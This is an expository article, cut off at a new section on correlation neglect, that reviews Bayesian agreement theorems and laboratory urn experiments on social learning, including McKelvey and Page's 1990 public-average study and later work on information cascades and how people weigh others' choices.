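# Do groups of people who share private signals reach consensus as Bayesian theory predicts? Experimental evidence on social learning

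## What Bayesian theory says about reaching agreement (1976 to 1986)

Social learning is the process by which people form beliefs about an unknown fact from what others say or do. An investor who watches a price move, or a juror who hears which way the others lean, learns something about other people's evidence. Economists and statisticians usually model this with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief from new evidence. Between 1976 and 1986 they proved several theorems showing that people who start from the same beliefs, use Bayes' rule correctly and keep learning each other's opinions must end up agreeing, even if their private evidence differs a great deal. Since 1990 experimenters have compared this prediction with the behaviour of real groups, usually using urns and coloured balls.

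### The urn task

Most of the experiments use a version of this task. There are two urns, a red one in which 60% of the balls are red and a green one in which 60% are green. The experimenter tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and does not tell the subjects which it is. Each subject then draws a ball from the chosen urn, looks at it in private and puts it back. The subjects guess the urn, learn something about the others' guesses, and guess again.

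The unknown urn is the *state*. The ball is a *private signal*, and its accuracy is the chance that its colour matches the urn, here 60%. The *prior* is the probability of each urn before anyone draws, which is one half. The *posterior* is the probability a subject assigns to an urn after seeing some evidence.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply on the scale of *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds for a state. On that scale independent pieces of evidence simply add up. A red ball is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to come from the red urn as from the green one, so it raises the log-odds for red by ln(1.5), about 0.405. A green ball lowers them by the same amount. With an even prior, then:

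log-odds for red = 0.405 × (red balls − green balls)

Five red balls and three green ones give log odds of 2 × 0.405, or about 0.81, in favor of the red urn. That corresponds to odds of 2.25 to 1, or a probability of about 69%. Only the difference between the number of red and green balls matters, so fifty-one red and forty-nine green also give about 69%.

The addition works because the balls are independent given the urn, which means that someone who knew the urn could not use one person's ball to predict another's. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014), a survey for mathematicians, uses the same sum for any kind of private signal that meets this condition.

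Suppose two people have each drawn a red ball. Both put the probability at 60%, so in one sense they already agree. But if they show each other what they drew, both should move to 69%. Averaging their opinions would leave them at 60%, with half of their evidence unused.

### Common knowledge and Aumann's theorem

People often learn each other's opinions without learning the evidence behind them. In a four-page paper, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem about this situation that relies on *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. *Common Knowledge* (Geanakoplos 1992) describes it as the limit of a potentially infinite chain of reasoning. Ordinary public events produce common knowledge, as when two people watch something happen and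 see each other watching.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have quite different evidence. Aumann considered the result mathematically trivial once the framework is in place.

A state can now be a fuller description that covers both the urn and who drew what. Each person's private information sorts the possible states into cells. A person knows which of their cells contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states inside it. The public set starts with person 1's cell containing the true state. It then expands to include every cell of person 2 that overlaps it, then every cell of person 1 that overlaps those, and so on until there are no new states to add. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout the public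 set, since each expansion adds one more layer of "she knows that he knows".

Suppose it is common knowledge that person 1 gives the event probability q₁ and person 2 gives it q₂. Then person 1 would give it q₁ in every one of person 1's cells inside the public set. Those cells cover the public set without overlapping, so the probability of the event given the whole public set is a weighted average of numbers that all equal q₁, and is therefore q₁. By the same reasoning for person 2, this probability is also q₂. Both calculations use the same prior, event and public set, so q₁ and q₂ are equal.

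An example in Aumann's paper shows that two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree. There are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and the event is {1,4}. Person 1 can tell only whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and person 2 can tell only whether it is in {1,2,3} or {4}. In state 1, person 1 assigns the event probability 1/2 and person 2 assigns it 1/3, and each knows the other's number. But person 2 does not know that person 1 knows person 2's number, because person 2 cannot rule out state 3, in which person 1 would not know whether person 2's number is 1/3 or 1.

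The theorem therefore assumes a common prior, Bayesian updating and common knowledge of the posteriors. Aumann took the common prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann saw that his result might count against this argument, because people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily". He thought this evidence inconclusive, since such people may also suspect one another of systematic errors in reasoning, of the kind that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described two years earlier.

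Agreement does not strictly require a shared prior. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) gives an example in which one person starts out certain that the state is a or b, and another starts out certain that it is c or d. If both learned that the state is a or b, they would agree, because each would then give a and b equal chances.

In an urn experiment, the prior is hardly in doubt because the experimenter tells everyone about the coin toss and the contents of the urns. If subjects still fail to agree, the likely causes are how they reason and how much they trust each other's reasoning. Researchers usually compare subjects' behavior with the *Bayesian benchmark*, which is what subjects would do if they all used Bayes' rule without error and this was common knowledge.

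### Talking until agreement

Aumann's theorem applies to people whose posteriors are already common knowledge, but he also sketched how posteriors might become common knowledge. In his example, two people consider every bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise their probability to 1/2.

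Suppose each person can make several tosses without knowing how many the other has made. One head leads to 2/3, but so do three heads and a tail. Likewise, one tail leads to 1/3, as do one head and three tails. Neither person can now infer the other's evidence from the posterior, and someone who has made four tosses may reasonably give their own evidence more weight. Their posteriors might still differ after one exchange, but Aumann expected the two to keep revising and exchanging them until they were equal.

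John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that two people who keep telling each other their probabilities for an event will eventually agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) restates the result for two people with a common prior and a finite number of possible states. They take turns announcing their probabilities, and each updates on what the other has just announced. An announcement can only rule states out, so after finitely many turns, further announcements rule out nothing and the probabilities stop changing. The posteriors are then common knowledge, and Aumann's theorem implies that they are equal.

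Liang (2022) gives a small example in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. There are nine equally likely states, 1 to 9, and the event is {3,4}. Person 1 learns only which of the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state. Person 2 learns only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. The true state is 1, and Person 1 speaks first.

| Turn | Statement | States that an outsider still thinks possible | What the listener learns about the state |
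|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person 1: 1/3 | 1 to 6 | Nothing; person 2 already knew it was 1 to 4 |
| 2 | Person 2: 1/2 | 1 to 4 | Nothing; person 1 already knew it was 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Person 1: 1/3 | 1 to 3 | It is not state 4 |
| 4 | Person 2: 1/3 | 1 to 3 | Nothing; they agree |

At turn 1, person 1 would give 1/3 in either {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, but 0 in {7,8,9}, so a statement of 1/3 rules out only {7,8,9}. At turn 2, person 2 would give 1/2 only in {1,2,3,4}, so everyone now knows that the state lies there. Neither listener has learned anything about the state from the other's statement.

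Turn 3 is the interesting one, because person 1 repeats the opening number and person 2 learns something from the repetition. Had person 1 been in the cell {4,5,6}, the statement at turn 2 would have left state 4 as the only possibility, and person 1 would now be certain of the event. Person 1 is not certain, so the state cannot be 4. Person 2 strikes it out and is left with {1,2,3} and a probability of 1/3. (In Liang's telling both people speak at once, so both repeat their first numbers before person 2 moves.)

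Person 2 has adopted person 1's probability, and person 1 has not changed theirs. This is the right outcome, since anyone who saw both people's information would know that the state is 1, 2 or 3 and would give the event a probability of 1/3. Averaging the opening statements would have produced 5/12, about 42%. A forum review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever*, published under the same title, contrasts this kind of inference with haggling. Each person treats the other's stated belief as a clue to what the other must have observed. The reviewer concedes that a human who tries this is likely to get stuck, unable to work out what a stated 70% implies. That worry seems fair, since the decisive clue here was person 1 repeating the same probability.

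According to Liang, two people reach agreement in fewer steps than the total number of cells they have, which is six in the example. This limit can be large when people have many possible observations. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number n there is a case in which two rational people repeat their different opinions n times and then suddenly agree. For approximate agreement, Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, cite a bound by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The number of rounds that two people need to come within ε of each other, except with probability δ, grows at most in proportion to 1/(δε²), however far apart they start. They need only exchange summaries of their beliefs.

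*Rational Dialogues* shows that any finite sequence of opinions could be the start of a conversation between two perfect Bayesians, for some set of states and cells. They might both say 1/4 for several turns and then jump together to 3/4. The one exception is that if one person announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. So a record of stubborn or erratic opinions does not by itself prove bad reasoning. To test the theory, an experimenter also has to know what private information people could have had. This is a large part of the appeal of urns, where the experimenter controls that information.

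The 1982 result holds even when messages arrive with uncertain delays, which may prevent people from ever reaching common knowledge as theorists usually define it. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proves that the two people still end in agreement, using a version of common knowledge based on when each person learns something rather than on one shared moment.

### Many people and one public number

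In larger groups people rarely hear every opinion, and they may see only a price, a poll or an average. Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page extended the theory to this case in a paper published in *Econometrica* in 1986. The working-paper version, *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Aggregate Statistics* (McKelvey and Page 1983), proves that if any number of people share a prior, and a suitable summary statistic of their posteriors becomes common knowledge, then all their posteriors must be the same. It also proves that if each person's information has finitely many cells, they reach this agreement in finitely many steps when someone keeps announcing the statistic and everyone keeps updating on it. McKelvey and Page had in mind market prices and the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates, sees a summary and revises.

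The class of suitable statistics is technical, but it includes the plain average, for which the argument is short. Suppose that the average is common knowledge, so that it is the same number throughout the public set. If a person's own probability varies from cell to cell within that set, Bayes' rule implies that it is higher on average when the event is true than when it is false. Nobody's probability can be lower on average when the event is true. So if even one person's probability varied, the group average would tend to be higher when the event is true, and it could not be constant. Each person's probability must therefore be constant across the public set and equal to the probability of the event given that set.

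In the urn task this can be very quick. Suppose three people have drawn one ball each, two red and one green. Their probabilities for the red urn are 60%, 60% and 40%, and the average is 53.3%. Only two reds and a green can produce that average, so everyone can work out what was drawn and move to 60%. If people had drawn different and unknown numbers of balls, the first average would be harder to interpret, and they might need several more averages. In *Public and private information*, McKelvey and Page (1990) later tested the theory in the laboratory and found that people only partly pooled their information.

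### Agreement is weaker than pooling

The theory makes three predictions that experiments can test separately. First, people should come to agree on probabilities. Second, when they can only make and observe choices, such as "red urn" or "green urn", they should come to agree on choices. Third, their opinions should come to reflect all the private signals in the group (*full pooling*), which can fail to happen even when the group agrees.

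Kong and Schoenebeck give the simplest case, which they call false consensus. Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and estimate the probability that the two results differ. Each estimates 1/2, whatever their own result. They agree immediately, and their agreement is common knowledge, but they learn nothing from each other's estimates, however often they repeat them. If they shared their results instead, they would know whether the coins differ.

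Such cases are rare in a sense that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis made precise in 1982. The forum review illustrates this with two dice and the event that they match. With fair dice, both people say 1/6 whatever they roll. If the six faces have slightly different chances, between 16.4% and 17.0%, each roll gives a different probability of a match, so the first announcement reveals the roll. This works only if people state and read probabilities to a tenth of a percent. If they rounded to whole percentages, five of the six faces would again lead to the same announcement, so the rarity of such cases is probably not much help with human subjects.

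The urn task has a better safeguard against agreement without full pooling of information, because its private signals are independent given the state. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2011), in *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*, prove that under this condition, people whose posteriors are common knowledge must share the probability they would hold if they had all seen every signal. Kong and Schoenebeck explain why by measuring how much each person's evidence could still improve the group's prediction of the state. When signals are independent given the state, the whole group's evidence can improve the prediction by at most the sum of what each member's evidence would add alone. Once n people nearly agree, each can add at most some small amount ε, so the group is missing at most nε. This bound fails for Alice's and Bob's coins, because neither coin alone helps predict the state but the two together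 determine it.

Agreement in this theorem means settled agreement that everyone knows about. The two people with a red ball each, both at 60%, agree only by coincidence and still have something to learn. The theorem also no longer applies if people might share a source. In another example from the forum review, a coin is biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, and someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, possibly the same one, and both see heads. Each is then 90% sure that the coin is biased towards heads. After Abigail announces this, Benjamin should go to about 94%, and they both settle there. If they shared everything they knew, they would be at 90% if they had seen the same flip and at about 99% if they had seen different ones.

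Choices carry less information than probabilities, but they too should converge. Mossel and Tamuz present a theorem by Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv about people in a network who repeatedly choose an action and observe their neighbours' actions. The people are *myopic*, meaning that each makes the best choice for the present round and does not try to influence what others do later. Anyone can copy a neighbour, so in the long run nobody can do worse than a neighbour does. If a chain of observation leads from every person to every other, everyone must do equally well in the end. Each person must then regard a neighbour's action as no worse than their own, so lasting disagreement is possible only between people who are indifferent between the actions. The theorem covers people who receive their private evidence once, at the start. When new private signals keep arriving, learning from choices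 can be slow even for perfect Bayesians.

Sometimes people's choices alone reveal all their private information. If eight people draw one ball each and everyone sees everyone's first guess, each guess reveals the color of that person's ball. If five people guess red and three guess green, all eight should guess red from the second round on.

In other arrangements, a group can agree on a choice and leave nearly all of its evidence unused. Mossel and Tamuz describe a "Senate" of a hundred people whose verdict makes the best use of their hundred signals. Everyone else sees the verdict and one signal of their own, and follows the verdict. With a senate of three and the 60% balls, the majority matches the urn 64.8% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 0.61. A person's own ball gives only 0.405, so even someone whose ball contradicts the verdict should follow it. A group of forty would then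 agree completely and be wrong 35% of the time, although all forty balls together would identify the right urn about nine times in ten. Adding more people would not help, because a single ball from a 60% urn is never strong enough evidence to outweigh the verdict. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz show that large groups avoid this problem if private signals can be arbitrarily strong, since someone will then have evidence that does outweigh it.

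## The first laboratory test: three people and a public average (1990)

McKelvey and Page had proved that perfect Bayesians will eventually agree if someone keeps announcing the average of their probabilities. They then tested the procedure on undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and published the results in *Econometrica* in 1990. The experiment had 40 runs over 10 sessions, with three subjects in each run. Caltech students are probably better at probability than most people, so this was a fairly favourable test for a theory that requires a lot of calculation.

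### The design

In each run, a random process had a success rate of either 0.6 or 0.4, and the subjects did not know which. Each subject privately saw the results of ten trials. This is the urn task with ten draws per person instead of one. Each subject then reported a probability that the rate was 0.6, learned the average of the three reports, and reported again. After five rounds of reports, McKelvey and Page revealed all 30 trials to everyone and asked for a sixth report.

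Pooling the evidence would raise a person's chance of guessing the rate correctly from about 73%, with ten trials, to about 86%, with all thirty. For the first five rounds, participants could learn about each other's trials only from the average.

The sixth round serves as a control because subjects saw all 30 trials and no longer had to infer what the others had seen. Comparing the fifth and sixth reports therefore shows roughly how much evidence the averages did not convey.

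### Paying for honest probabilities

An experiment like this needs a payment rule that rewards subjects for reporting their actual beliefs. Paying in proportion to the probability that a subject gave to the true state does not work, because a subject who is 60% sure would earn the most on average by reporting 100%.

McKelvey and Page used a quadratic formula instead. If a subject reports probability q for the higher rate, the subject's chance of winning a fixed prize is:

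- 1 − (1 − q)² if the rate is 0.6
- 1 − q² if the rate is 0.4

For someone who really thinks the probability is p, the overall chance of winning works out to

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q equals p. So an honest report is best, and any other report is worse by the square of its error.

The formula sets the chance of winning a fixed prize, rather than an amount of money, because some subjects are risk averse. If it set an amount of money, a cautious subject would shade the report towards one half to make the two possible payments more equal. With a single fixed prize, a subject can only win or not win, so both cautious and reckless subjects should want the highest chance of winning. McKelvey and Page were among the first to combine the quadratic formula with a lottery, a method economists now call the binarized scoring rule.

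Its weakness is that errors reduce the chance of winning only slightly. Reporting 0.4 when the right answer is 0.3 lowers it by one percentage point. A subject who ignored the evidence and always reported one half would win 75% of the time. Perfect reports would win about 83% of the time if based on ten private trials and about 90% if based on all thirty. Decoding the averages therefore raised the chance of winning by about seven or eight percentage points.

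### How perfect Bayesians would do it

In McKelvey and Page's example, the three subjects see 4, 8 and 5 successes. As with the balls, only the difference between successes and failures matters. The first subject has two more failures than successes, which gives log-odds of −0.81 and a probability of about 0.30. The second has six more successes than failures and should report 0.92, and the third should report 0.50. The public average is 0.57.

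Subject 1 knows their own count and can look for pairs of counts for the other two that would explain the average. If the others had 8 and 5 successes, the average would be 0.576. If they had 6 each, it would be 0.564. No other pair brings it within a hundredth of 0.57, so Subject 1 concludes that the group had either 17 or 16 successes in total. The other two can reach the same two totals by following the same steps from their own counts.

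Subject 1 should think a total of 16 more likely than 17, with a chance of about 61%, because two counts of 6 are more likely than an 8 and a 5. The probability of the higher rate is 0.69 if the total is 16 and 0.84 if it is 17. Weighting these probabilities by the chance of each total gives subject 1 a second report of about 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.82 and 0.72 for subjects 2 and 3.

| | Successes | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
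|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Subject 2 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Subject 3 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Public average | | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Subject 1 can work out the total from the second average. If the others had each seen 6 successes, both would already have been nearly certain that the total was 16 and would have reported about 0.69, making the average 0.71. The actual average is 0.76, so subject 1 can rule out that case. By round three everyone knows that the total is 17 and reports 0.84.

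Subject 1 may never find out who had the 8 and who had the 5, but doesn't need to, because the total contains all the evidence about the rate. Different pairs of counts can also have the same average. A 4 and a 6, a 3 and a 7, and two 5s all do, but each pair totals ten successes and so gives the same evidence about the rate.

### What the subjects did

The errors began in the first round, before anyone had seen an average. Subjects reported probabilities that were too close to one half, giving about 0.4 where 0.3 was right and about 0.8 where 0.96 was right. These errors are large on the log-odds scale. Seeing one more failure than successes would justify a report of 0.4, but these subjects had seen two more. Subjects who should have reported 0.96 had seen nine successes and one failure, a surplus of eight, but a report of 0.8 reflects a surplus of only about three and a half. In both cases,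 the reports reflected half the evidence or less. Later experiments have many times found this *under-reaction*, in which people change a belief less than the evidence warrants.

Subjects did learn from the public average. McKelvey and Page estimated by regression that the weight the reports gave to private information fell from 0.81 in the first round to 0.22 in the fifth. Theory predicts this decline, because once people have worked out the group's total, their own ten trials should matter only as part of it. But the Bayesians in the worked example need two averages to work out the total, and the students had only partly done so after four.

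Inexperienced subjects reached 69% efficiency relative to the theoretical model, and experienced subjects reached 85%. Practice thus removed about half of the shortfall, which suggests that some of it came from unfamiliarity with the task rather than a fixed limit on how people reason. Unfamiliarity does not explain the remaining 15% as easily.

Performance declined in the fifth round, which McKelvey and Page attribute to errors that fed back into the average. To see how such errors can mislead, suppose that in the first round one subject sees 4 successes and reports 0.4, a second sees 9 and reports 0.8, and a third sees 5 and correctly reports 0.5. The average is 0.57, but correct reports would have averaged 0.59. If the third subject is a perfect Bayesian who assumes the others are too, they will infer a total of 16 or 17, as in the earlier example, and report about 0.72. The true total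 is 18, for which the correct report is 0.92.

So the third subject applies Bayes' rule correctly but still ends up far too cautious. This subject's report then enters the next average and misleads the other two, so one careless member is enough to pull all three away from the Bayesian benchmark. To do better, the third subject would need to know how the others tend to err, which the subject could not learn from the theorem or the instructions. A subject who suspected errors but did not know their direction might reasonably give the average less weight than the theory prescribes.

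Performance improved sharply in the sixth round, when the subjects saw all 30 trials. They could evidently use the group's evidence when they saw it directly, but they had not managed to extract it from a series of averages. McKelvey and Page concluded that the theoretical model "roughly predicts the observed behavior" but that people pooled their information incompletely and less efficiently than the model requires.

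### Did the payment rule pull reports towards one half?

Another possible explanation for the cautious first reports is that subjects reported less confidence than they had. A subject who thinks the higher rate has probability 0.96 and reports 0.96 will almost certainly win if it is the true rate, but has only an 8% chance of winning if it is not. Reporting 0.8 instead raises the second figure to 36% and lowers the first to 96%. This is a bad trade because the second case is so unlikely. It can still look attractive as insurance, and it lowers the overall chance of winning by less than three percentage points.

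Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people make this trade under the same scoring formula. They told students the probability that a red urn had been chosen, such as 80%, and asked for that probability back before showing any draws, so the students had nothing to infer. In the main version, the screen showed the chances of winning for each possible report. Students misreported the probability 41.5% of the time, and when it was not one half, most of their errors were towards one half. In another version, students knew that honest reports maximised their chance of winning but did not see the chances for each report. They misreported 21.7% of the time, with no systematic bias.

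Other versions of the experiment point to the same cause. Danz and colleagues gave one group a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, and the pull towards one half disappeared, although many errors remained. Another group saw their chances of winning only as feedback after each period. Their rate of misreporting rose from 21.7% in the first two periods to 34.2% in the last two, so they seem to have learned to make the bad trade. Some students explained their choices afterwards. One, who admitted to being risk-averse, mostly reported 50%, which guarantees a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it is.

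This is a problem for the first-round results of 1990, since some of the apparent under-reaction may be insurance, though probably not all of it. Even with the figures on the screen, students in Danz and colleagues' study correctly reported lopsided probabilities almost half the time, and some of their errors went towards the nearer extreme. It would take a stronger pull than that to move the usual report from 0.96 to 0.8. But the temptation grows as beliefs become more certain, and the most lopsided probability in their study was 80%.

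The payment rule is a weaker explanation for the later rounds. It was the same in rounds five and six, so it cannot by itself have produced the jump between them. That jump is better evidence of incomplete pooling than the level of the reports in any single round.

### Hanson's correction

A subject in the first four rounds also had a possible reason to misreport on purpose. Each report earned a chance of the prize, but it also moved the average and so affected the others' next reports. A small misreport would barely reduce the subject's chance of the prize in that round, because the penalty was the square of the error. The subject might gain more than that in later rounds if the misreport led the others to reveal more about their trials.

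The 1990 article contained a flawed proof that if everyone else reported myopically, giving their honest probability each time, nobody could gain by doing anything else. Game theorists call such a situation a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out the error in a two-page note, *Correction to McKelvey and Page* (1996). He explains in *Robin Hanson's Social Science Publications with Short Abstracts* that the article miscalculated what myopic responses would lead to under the experiment's payoffs, and that "we lack game-theoretical predictions to compare with the experimental results" as a result.

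After the correction, we can no longer assume that rational subjects who cared about all their payoffs would have announced their honest probabilities in this experiment. Their reports could, in principle, differ from the Bayesian figures even if they reasoned well, because they were playing strategically. The correction does not change the data or the theorem about people who announce their honest probabilities.

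Strategic reporting seems unlikely to have been the main cause of the groups' poor performance. Subjects had nothing left to gain from influencing others in the fifth round, because all 30 trials were about to become public. Their reports should therefore have been most honest in that round, yet performance declined. These subjects already found it difficult to decode an honest average, and planning a profitable distortion of it would have been much harder.

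### What one average could not reveal

The design makes it hard to say which step of the reasoning failed. If the subjects had seen each other's individual reports, the inference would have been much easier. There are eleven possible counts, each with its own probability, so a truthful Bayesian report of 0.92 can only mean 8 successes, and three Bayesians would reach consensus in round two. With an average, people have to work backwards from one number to two unknown counts. Subjects who failed at this may have found the problem too hard, distrusted the others' arithmetic, or never thought of the average as evidence about trials. Any of these would keep their estimates too close to what their private evidence implied.

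In theory, consensus is possible with even less public information than an average. Hanson proved in 1998 that perfect Bayesians reach it if someone repeatedly announces who holds the highest estimate but not what that estimate is. The students had trouble even with an average, so real people seem unlikely to reach consensus this way.

Even if a repeated poll pools information incompletely, it may still combine opinions better than the alternatives. Healy, Linardi and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Markets*, compared several methods in the laboratory. When there were few traders and the information was complex, a similar repeated poll did better than a standard market, in which people buy and sell bets on the outcome.

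McKelvey and Page's subjects also received all their private signals at the start. The evidence in a run came from at most 30 trials, and perfect Bayesians would often have fully used it by round three. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about groups whose members keep getting new evidence while they are still working out what to make of the others' statements. The subjects could also state their beliefs as exact probabilities. People watching one another in a market or on a street can rarely do this, and usually see only what the others chose.

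## How people weigh earlier choices when each person decides once (1997 to 2022)

In the 1990s experimenters began using queues to study people who see only one another's choices. Each subject draws a ball privately, sees the guesses but not the balls of everyone ahead, and makes a single guess about the urn. Payment depends only on that guess, so nobody gains by misleading the people behind, whereas subjects in McKelvey and Page's experiment could in principle have gained by misleading others. The arithmetic is also easier than working out what an average reveals. However, even perfect Bayesians may stop learning in such a queue after only two guesses.

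### How a cascade starts

In the 60% urn example, the first person guesses red, which reveals a red ball. The second person also guesses red. If people follow their own ball when the evidence is evenly balanced, this guess reveals a red ball too. Together the two guesses are worth 2 × 0.405 = 0.81 in favour of the red urn. If the third person draws a green ball, the total falls to 0.405, which still makes the red urn 60% likely. The third person should therefore guess red whichever colour they draw. The fourth person learns nothing new from that guess, so they face the same problem and should also guess red, as should everyone after them.

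This is an *information cascade*, where a person's best choice no longer depends on their private signal. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys the theory, which goes back to articles from 1992. In its version, people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. The second red guess is then weaker evidence, worth only about 0.13, because the second person might have drawn a green ball and tossed a coin. But a third person with a green ball would still give the red urn a 53% probability, so they should guess red.

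A cascade can easily be wrong. If people follow their own ball when the evidence is balanced, one red guess and one green guess cancel out, and the cascade goes to whichever colour first gets two guesses ahead. If each ball has a 60% chance of indicating the right colour, the cascade settles on the wrong one about 31% of the time, however long the queue. The evidence behind a cascade is also weak, so anyone who arrives with a private signal more than about 69% accurate should ignore the queue and follow the signal.

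Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish a cascade from a herd, in which everyone behaves alike from some point on. Ten people in a row might guess red only because each drew a red ball, which would be a herd but not a cascade. Someone who saw only the guesses could not tell the two apart, but an experimenter can, by looking at what people guess when their own ball disagrees with the earlier guesses.

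### The first cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, used urns in which two-thirds of the balls had the urn's colour. Six subjects guessed in random order which urn was in use, each after seeing one private draw and hearing the earlier guesses. In the version with mirror-image urns, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 periods in which the earlier guesses leaned far enough one way to allow one, so many subjects were willing to guess against their own draw.

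Other economists soon questioned whether subjects in these cascades were using Bayes' rule. A subject whose ball matches the earlier guesses will usually make the same guess whether or not they use the rule, so most decisions in a queue are weak evidence of how people think. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran an experiment to test whether cascades happen "for the right reasons". They found little support for Bayesian updating, and the rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

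### How much evidence does it take to follow others?

Relying on one's own signal can be reasonable, because if the people ahead make mistakes, their guesses are less informative than the theory assumes. To allow for this, Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, and examined which guesses would have earned more. He grouped subjects who had seen the same earlier guesses and the same private signal, and counted how often that signal was wrong. If it was wrong more than half the time, subjects in that situation should have gone against it, whatever mistakes their predecessors had made.

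When going against their own signal was the better choice, subjects did so only 44% of the time. On average, they contradicted their signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, while a person with correct expectations would do so as soon as the odds passed 1 to 1. In *The Wisdom Of Others*, a blog post about the result, Hanson suggests that copying others makes people look unsure of their own judgement. That may well matter in an office, but it should matter less in experiments that hide who made which guess.

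Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected to Weizsäcker's method in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment published in a journal the next year. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from how often they were right in the data, although the experimenters had told the subjects the true accuracy. In a small sample of decisions, the two can differ by chance. Suppose twelve subjects go first in their queues, each with a ball that has a 60% chance of pointing to the right urn, and seven of the balls point to the wrong one. The estimate then implies that all twelve should have gone against their ball, when they had no reason to. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found four experimental treatments in which the estimates implied this about the people who went first.

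They also tried Weizsäcker's method on simulated players who have correct beliefs but make random mistakes, less often when a mistake costs more. Such players contradict their signal half the time when it has exactly a one-half chance of being wrong. The method put that point at 0.66 for error-prone players and 0.56 for careful ones, so it would wrongly indicate that these players were biased towards their own signals.

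Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the true accuracies. They had slightly more data, 30,683 decisions, but about 95% of it overlapped with Weizsäcker's, so the change of method probably accounts for most of the difference in results. The point at which people were as likely as not to contradict their signal fell from 0.68 to 0.61, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. Subjects contradicted their signal 60% of the time when doing so paid better, and earned 87% of the best possible amount in those situations. When following the signal paid better, they did so 92% of the time and earned 93% of the best possible amount.

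The 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing at random also earns money. If the better guess is right 62% of the time, tossing a coin earns 81% of the best possible amount. Still, the corrected bias is much smaller than the original one, and it may shrink with practice. The same three researchers found almost no bias in a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, in which subjects faced a great many situations.

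### When the ball contradicts the earlier guess

A red-or-green guess shows which color a subject thinks is more likely, but not how much more likely. De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues asked students at University College London for probabilities instead, in *Non-Bayesian Updating in a Social Learning Experiment* (working paper 2018, journal article 2022). A good was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and each private signal was 70% accurate. One subject saw a signal and stated the probability that the good was worth 100. The next subject saw that statement and gave a probability, then saw their own signal and gave another.

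If the first subject says 70%, a Bayesian who trusts that subject should also say 70% before seeing a signal of their own. A good signal should then raise their estimate to about 84%, and a bad one should lower it to 50%. Subjects who doubt their predecessor may start lower, for example at 65%, but this does not change how they should treat their own signal. A bad signal multiplies the odds by 30/70 wherever they start, so 65% should become about 44%.

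Among students who saw only a private signal, the median answer agreed with Bayes' rule, although individual answers varied a lot. Those who saw only a predecessor's statement gave it too little weight. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026) reports the same tendency for information people collect from others. When the students then received their own signal, they gave it the correct weight if it agreed with their first answer. If it disagreed, they gave it considerably more weight than it deserved, as though they had seen more than one signal.

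De Filippis and colleagues tested whether the asymmetry arises because people overreact to any surprise. They had other students see both signals themselves, one after the other, and the asymmetry disappeared. It therefore seems to depend on the evidence coming through another person.

The researchers suggest that a contradicting signal makes people trust their predecessor less. A subject whose estimate is 65% sees a bad signal, decides that the predecessor must have made a mistake, disregards the predecessor's statement and ends up at 30%. This counts the doubt twice, because the 65% already included it. In a further treatment, the researchers asked the second subject how likely it was that the predecessor had seen a good signal. A Bayesian who begins at 90% should drop only to about 87% after a contradicting signal. The students lowered their answers substantially, which supports the explanation.

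This also helps explain why earlier researchers thought that people overweight their own signals in general. In the older experiments, a subject whose signal agreed with the earlier guesses made the same guess however much weight they gave it, so a bias could show up only when the signal contradicted those guesses.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the evidence so far, people seem to learn too little from others. But they can also give others' choices too much weight when they treat choices that rest on shared sources as independent evidence, a mistake called *correlation neglect*.

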